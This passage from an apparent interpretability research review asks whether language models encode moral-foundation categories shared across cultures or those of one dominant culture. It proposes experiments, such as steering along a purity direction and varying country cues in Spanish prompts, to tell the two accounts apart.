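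Dividing authority into family and institutional authority also improved the predictions. A single authority direction may therefore mix two concerns that are distinct in Confucian ethics.

### Shared categories or one culture's categories

These results have two main possible explanations. The first is that models have moral categories that suit many cultures, and the cultural setting changes how they use them. The same purity direction would respond to a defiled temple in Ohio and to a Brahmin son's meal, but the meal would count as a breach only in the relevant cultural setting, and purity would affect the verdict more in some countries than in others. The second is that models have the categories of one dominant culture, probably that of English-speaking internet users, and apply them to everyone. A model might then know the rule about the meal without that knowledge affecting its moral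 judgment.

Both accounts predict that a foundation's directions will be similar across languages, so the similarities found so far aren't evidence for one over the other, even where training data doesn't explain them. The accounts make different predictions about other measurements.

| Experiment | Shared categories, used differently | One culture's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Apply an American purity direction to breaches that Indian writers chose, with the setting named | It separates them from matched neutral scenes | It misses those without an American counterpart |
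| Name different countries before the same scene | The scene's projection changes, or its effect on the verdict does | The model can state the local rule, but neither changes |
| Steer along purity by the same amount in an Egyptian and a New Zealand setting | Verdicts move more in the Egyptian setting | Verdicts move about equally |
| Switch off culture-general neurons | Verdicts for different countries become more alike | Only factual answers about the countries get worse |

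All four predictions are still untested for moral foundations. Yamamoto and colleagues came closest to testing the last one, but they measured predictions of survey answers instead of verdicts. Cheng and Hale's model often sorted filial piety under care, which fits the second account. But the model learned that sorting from the English labels, so the error may not reflect the categories it had learned before.

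*One Model, Many Morals* also seems to favour the second account, since the reasoning stayed similar and the choices didn't follow local values. But its dilemmas test the first account fairly only if a model infers the culture from the language, and Veselovsky and colleagues showed that models often fail to do this even on questions about names and cities. Without a cue in the prompt to use its categories differently, a model with flexible categories would match local values just as poorly.

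The answer may also vary by foundation, since care could be broadly shared while purity follows American examples. It could also depend on the amount of training text. Chelombitko and colleagues describe CultureScope, a 2025 method that measures how far a model's representation of a less documented culture is mixed up with that of a dominant one. Measured this way, mixing was lower for the least documented cultures, because the model knew less about them. A low score can therefore mean ignorance, so researchers should first check that a model can state the local norm.

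Spanish would be a good language for the second experiment in the table. Researchers could collect scenes from Argentina, Peru and Spain, have people in each country judge all of them, and give a model each scene after the sentence "I live in Argentina", "I live in Peru" or "I live in Spain". If the projection of the model's activations on the purity direction followed the local judgments, language could not be the reason, because every prompt would be in Spanish. Any added sentence shifts the activations somewhat, so the experiment would also need a control such as "I live on the third floor".
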